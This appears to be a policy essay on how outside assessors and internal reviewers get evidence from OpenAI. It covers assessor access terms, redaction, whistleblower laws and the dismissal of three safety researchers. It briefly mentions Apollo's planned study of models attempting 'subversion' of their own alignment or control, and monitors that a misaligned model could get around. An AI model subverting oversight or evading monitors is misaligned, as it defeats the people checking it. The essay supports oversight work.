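| METR, second assessment | How well OpenAI's monitors work | Scope not yet agreed in November |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |
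| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, safety case documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. It plans one report on the first question and another on the other three.

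METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to Mowshowitz.

Goodfire is the least like an independent auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

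Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms that bear on this information gap. Transluce's staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

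### Redaction and the rule on what employees say

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). That promise is hard to enforce, because a damaging transcript can also contain trade secrets, and Apollo may never see enough of it to judge why OpenAI withheld it.

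Before Apollo publishes its findings, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it looks bad. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who brought Apollo bad news about a model would therefore be identified to the company. That may deter people, particularly after OpenAI dismissed the METR and Redwood investigators' technical contact in October, which the company says was for mishandling sensitive information.

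Apollo can't publish even an authorised employee's claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that colleagues abandoned an alarming test run, for example, Apollo could establish this by finding the run. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a good reason for the rule, since employees get things wrong and a published rumour about a model's behaviour could be damaging and false. But the rule makes interviews much more useful as leads than as evidence, so Apollo needs access to the files to follow up those leads.

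The right to report refusals is probably the most valuable term in these agreements. In Dye's model of disclosure, a team with bad results can stay silent because nobody else knows the results exist. Once an assessor publishes a refusal, readers know there was something to ask for, though they still learn nothing about runs the assessor never heard of.

Redaction matters less inside the company than outside it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee with disputes about access. This gives the directors a second source of information, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't provide. Transluce's published terms don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so the internal reviewers may have to ask the directors or executives for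 a copy of the findings.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that the company was quietly walking back Altman's pledge. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports his main point.

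OpenAI says it designed the terms to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The security argument is strong for restricting access to model weights. It is weaker for limiting conversations with staff, since the assessors already work on OpenAI's devices and the company screens at least some of them in advance. For Slack, the argument's strength is between the two, because Slack probably contains customer data and personal messages as well as discussions of tests, but OpenAI could open selected project channels to them.

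By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in a dispute over the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as one part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access while talks were still going on. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

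One training run might be enough to examine whether training encouraged subversion, but it couldn't show that models had never attempted subversion across OpenAI's internal use, which Apollo is also supposed to check. Chen's answer doesn't rule out OpenAI providing that evidence later. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

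Apollo Research has shown that it is willing to withhold a verdict. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. The directors would still learn from an inconclusive report on OpenAI that an important safety claim remained unverified, though the report wouldn't by itself stop a release.

### Which pilots test the evidence behind a release?

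Most of the pilots examine models or monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside a model, and METR's second assessment, if it goes ahead, will cover monitors. Apollo and METR's first assessment may produce new evidence that OpenAI's tests missed, which a release reviewer would want. But the assessors could do all of this without learning what a reviewer had read before approving a model.

Transluce comes closest to closing the gap because it examines the tests themselves. Using transcripts of earlier runs and the safety case documents, it could find that a reassuring score was based partly on crashed runs, or that nobody had tested for a certain kind of deception. But it will see only selected tests, and those concern alignment rather than the hacking or biological abilities that can trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards.

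None of the pilots, as described in November, is meant to compare a Capabilities Report with the run files or to check whether OpenAI followed its own release procedure. Mowshowitz thinks an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models, give Transluce deeper access to the alignment tests and include information on how test results inform release decisions. They have not settled the details, and the assessment's value will depend on what OpenAI shares about those decisions. If OpenAI only describes its procedure, Transluce may learn little that isn't already in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI shares the records of a past release, Transluce could trace one bad result from the run files to the report, and then to what the decision-maker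 read.

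## What can a reviewer do when evidence is withheld?

An outside assessor who is refused a file may be able to publish the refusal, but an internal reviewer usually has to deal with it inside the company. Suppose that in the hacking example, where the reported score is 20% against a limit of 35%, an engineer mentions over lunch that a run in March "got a lot further". The report doesn't include that run, and the launch is ten days away.

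The reviewer can ask the team, record an objection, go to the executive in charge, use an internal channel for concerns, try to reach the board, or report to a public authority. The later steps generally require more proof, and so far the reviewer has only a remark made over lunch.

### Asking the team and recording an objection

A reviewer can ask for evidence without proving that any was withheld, but has to know what to ask for. A request for "anything else that is relevant" lets the team decide what is relevant. A request for "the transcripts and settings for every hacking run in March, including runs you consider invalid" is much harder to evade, but the reviewer could write it only because of the engineer's remark. The team may have a good reason for considering a run invalid, such as a bug that let the model see the solutions, but a reviewer who can't open the files has to take the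 team's word for it.

If the files don't arrive, the reviewer can record an objection, stating what is missing, how it could change the decision and what would settle the matter. The reviewer might write, "The March run may have exceeded the 35% limit. I can't support the release until I have read the transcripts, which will take a day." This is harder to overrule than "I am worried about this model", and the reviewer has to show only that a quick check could matter, not that the model is dangerous. Even so, an executive comparing a reported score with a worry about a missing file may well trust the score.

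### The executive in charge

An executive could have the files opened within minutes, but would probably ask the team for its side first, and the team knows what happened in March. So the reviewer needs proof that the run took place, such as a record of computing use or a second colleague who remembers it. Even with good proof, the executive may not act. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring in 2026 say nothing changed.

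A reviewer in Europe may be able to quote a written commitment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must define who is responsible for managing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They must also give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge".

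That phrase comes closer than any other rule discussed here to giving internal reviewers a right of access. It covers only people whom the company has made responsible for risk, though, and it doesn't specify any files. A reviewer could cite it if an executive refuses to release the March transcripts, but the company could answer that a summary was appropriate.

The Code also says regulators will presume a company's arrangement is good enough if one executive supports and monitors risk management, including risk assessments, and does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so a company organised like OpenAI would have to give this role to somebody else to benefit from the presumption. Reviewers could then go to an executive who wasn't also responsible for developing the model.

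Companies that sign the Code must also keep detailed descriptions of the tests they conduct under it, including the results, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore have a clearer right to see some test results than a company's own safety reviewers do.

### An internal channel and the board

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let "covered employees" report concerns anonymously (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. A safety reviewer almost certainly qualifies. The company must give the person who reported the concern monthly updates. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors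 at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

The reviewer needs only to believe in good faith that the information points to a violation of the Act or to a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, is much the same as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The reviewer in the hacking example might not meet even this fairly low standard of proof. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not attacks that a human directs. If the reviewer mainly fears that criminals will use the model, the danger might not count, however large it is.

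A reviewer also has trouble staying anonymous when few people know about the evidence. If only the reviewer and five engineers know about the March run, the company can narrow the source of any report that mentions it to six people. But if the report leaves the run out, the investigator won't know what to look for.

Quarterly reports may reach the board too late. If a company shares concerns only as often as SB 53 requires, directors will wait an average of six and a half weeks to hear about one, and the launch in the example is ten days away. The reporting requirement is still valuable because it doesn't depend on luck. OpenAI's directors first heard about the India test because an employee happened to pull one of them aside. In an urgent case, a reviewer at OpenAI could write directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require information from executives, but would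 probably still need to tell the directors which run to ask about.

### Reporting to an authority

SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against covered employees who take information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers because it can protect employees who turn out to be wrong.

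Reasonable cause is a higher standard than good faith, though, and LawAI found that an employee could properly use the anonymous channel in good faith without meeting it. If the company then identified and punished them, they would have no claim under SB 53's main protection against retaliation. A reviewer who hasn't seen the evidence is especially likely to be in this position, because the missing files might have supplied the reasonable cause.

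It may be easier for a reviewer to prove that a company broke a rule than that its model is catastrophically dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to send reviewers every test result, a reviewer could report a violation by showing that a test took place and that nobody sent them the result. This works only if the promise is specific. If the company promises only "relevant materials", it can argue that an abandoned test was irrelevant.

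SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Executives who publish a reassuring summary because their staff hid the March run from them might therefore have a defence. The exception doesn't apply to a failure to follow the framework.

The engineer from the lunch conversation also has some protection, because any employee can report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, even if they aren't a covered employee, according to LawAI. Contractors generally can't rely on these protections, although AI companies often hire them to attack and test models. A task force convened by California's governor recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion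 of Whistleblower Protections*.

A report to the authorities wouldn't necessarily stop the launch. LawAI notes that the state office that receives reports of safety incidents has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the Act's transparency rules, but the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

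Nothing in SB 53 entitles a reviewer to see the evidence. A reviewer who searches for the March transcripts without permission could give the company the kind of independent reason for dismissal it would need in court.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers matters such as transparency, reporting and violations, but has no section on whistleblowers. Reviewers in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI says is broader than California's because it extends to contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person. A reviewer worried about a model that might kill 20 people could therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

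Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Like California's SB 53, it requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as improvements on California's whistleblower protections. A more promising difference is that Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect "good-faith disclosures" of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If the courts read that wording literally, a reviewer with little evidence might qualify for protection more easily in Illinois.

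The biggest change under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the annual audit. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", though the company can require the auditor to read the files on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must assess internal controls in detail, including how far the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for them.

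An auditor could therefore find the March run and report that the company's reviewers had no way to find it. But the auditor might arrive eleven months after the launch, and the auditor's access to the files doesn't extend to reviewers. Companies must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it but can redact trade secrets and security details, so a reviewer might learn that there was a problem but not which run was missing.

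On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor and a committee would give a reviewer two more places to take a concern. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so if a company ignored a reviewer, the reviewer could do little more than point out that the company had broken its commitment.

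The table separates the processes a company must have from any right to see evidence.

| Rule | Process | Who can see evidence | What an internal reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | Clear responsibility for risk, with suitable resources | AI Office can request descriptions of tests and results | "Access to information and knowledge", if responsible for risk; no specific files |
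| California SB 53 | Published framework; anonymous channel | State receives summaries | Protection for some reports; no access |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework | State receives summaries | No whistleblower section; general state law applies |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Published framework; anonymous channel; yearly audit | Auditor sees whatever is reasonably necessary | Protection for some reports; an auditor who may find the same gap |
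| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Depends on what each company agrees | More people to tell, but no way to enforce it |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI.

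Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

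Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and that the IT department hadn't removed her access when she asked.

OpenAI denies retaliating. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

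OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke or what the further breach of trust was. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable but prevents anyone from checking its account. The descriptions of what OpenAI told the researchers come only from the researchers, and METR declined to comment. It is also unclear whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. Knowing that would provide some of the best evidence of whether the stated reasons were a pretext.

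SB 53 might protect only part of what the researchers describe. The Act's whistleblower section doesn't protect sharing information with METR, because METR is not a public authority or a manager. Korbak's warnings to his managers about monitoring might be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. If he brought a claim and showed that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would then have to prove that it had independent reasons for dismissing him.

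### Why unclear rules deter people either way

If the researchers are right, their former colleagues have learned that they can be fired for advocating safety, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the firing offense was handling information in certain ways, and the colleagues may not know which ones. In either case, a cautious reviewer might respond by talking less.

Suppose a reviewer sometimes wants an outside expert's opinion on a strange transcript, and each time is 95% sure that company rules allow sharing it. If they share 20 transcripts in a year, the chance of breaking a rule at least once is about 64%. The reviewer might reasonably stop consulting experts, even though the rules would have allowed about 19 of the 20 requests. The company would then lose the experts' advice without having decided to forbid it.

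The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it, calls clear rules a key early test of the company. He also argues that OpenAI's statements in favour of open discussion can't alone reassure staff, because the company would make them whether or not it meant them. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but employees would find this easier to believe if they could see which mistakes it had forgiven.

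OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research lists authorised employees, which makes one boundary clearer, at least for that pilot. The list doesn't help a reviewer who isn't on it and wants to know whether they can describe a missing test run to someone outside the company.

Wang's account also raises a problem inside the company. A reviewer may still be able to open files from an old project because nobody has removed their access, but not know whether they are allowed to look. In the hacking example, a reviewer who found the March transcripts this way might be afraid to use them. A company could avoid this by stating in writing what reviewers may open, with whom they may discuss it, and whom to ask when they are unsure. If it later dismissed a reviewer for breaking those rules, it could also give the reasons in writing.

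### Would more disclosure help?

A reviewer would have less need to blow the whistle if the company had to report more. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers report on models they use internally for important work such as AI research. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and how the company governs their use. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

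The proposal has two tiers. The public would get a summary, for example that a company uses a model to write code and monitors its output. Regulators or trusted outsiders such as METR would get the sensitive details in confidence, including how monitors work or how much computing power the company devotes to internal models. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, since publishing exactly how a monitor works could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around it.

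Both tiers could help internal reviewers, though neither is meant for them. Charnock and colleagues would like companies to disclose what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. If a company publicly claimed 90%, a reviewer who knew of a major system whose changes nobody checked would have a specific statement to challenge. In California, they might also have reasonable cause to report the statement as misleading. They wouldn't have to prove that the unchecked changes were dangerous.

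The confidential tier could also give reviewers a reason to demand evidence, depending on who writes the report. Charnock and colleagues leave that choice to each company and mention legal staff, technical staff or a dedicated team as possibilities. If safety reviewers had to sign the report, they could refuse until they had seen the March run. If the deployment team wrote it alone, the regulator might receive a more detailed account that was as incomplete as the one the reviewer got.

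Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports and that a company could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators could later compare a written record with what happened. That is plausible for false claims that an incident would expose, but a missing test run might never be discovered. They also note that having to publish unflattering findings could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Confidential reporting should reduce this problem, though a company may not want a regulator to see bad results either.

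The proposal also omits the number of internal deployments active at any one time and how long each has been running. Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies for this information but gave it a lower priority than what the models do and how staff monitor them. That is probably the right order for a regulator with limited time. An internal reviewer might prefer the count because, like a bank's inventory of models, it would show whether some deployments had never come up for review.
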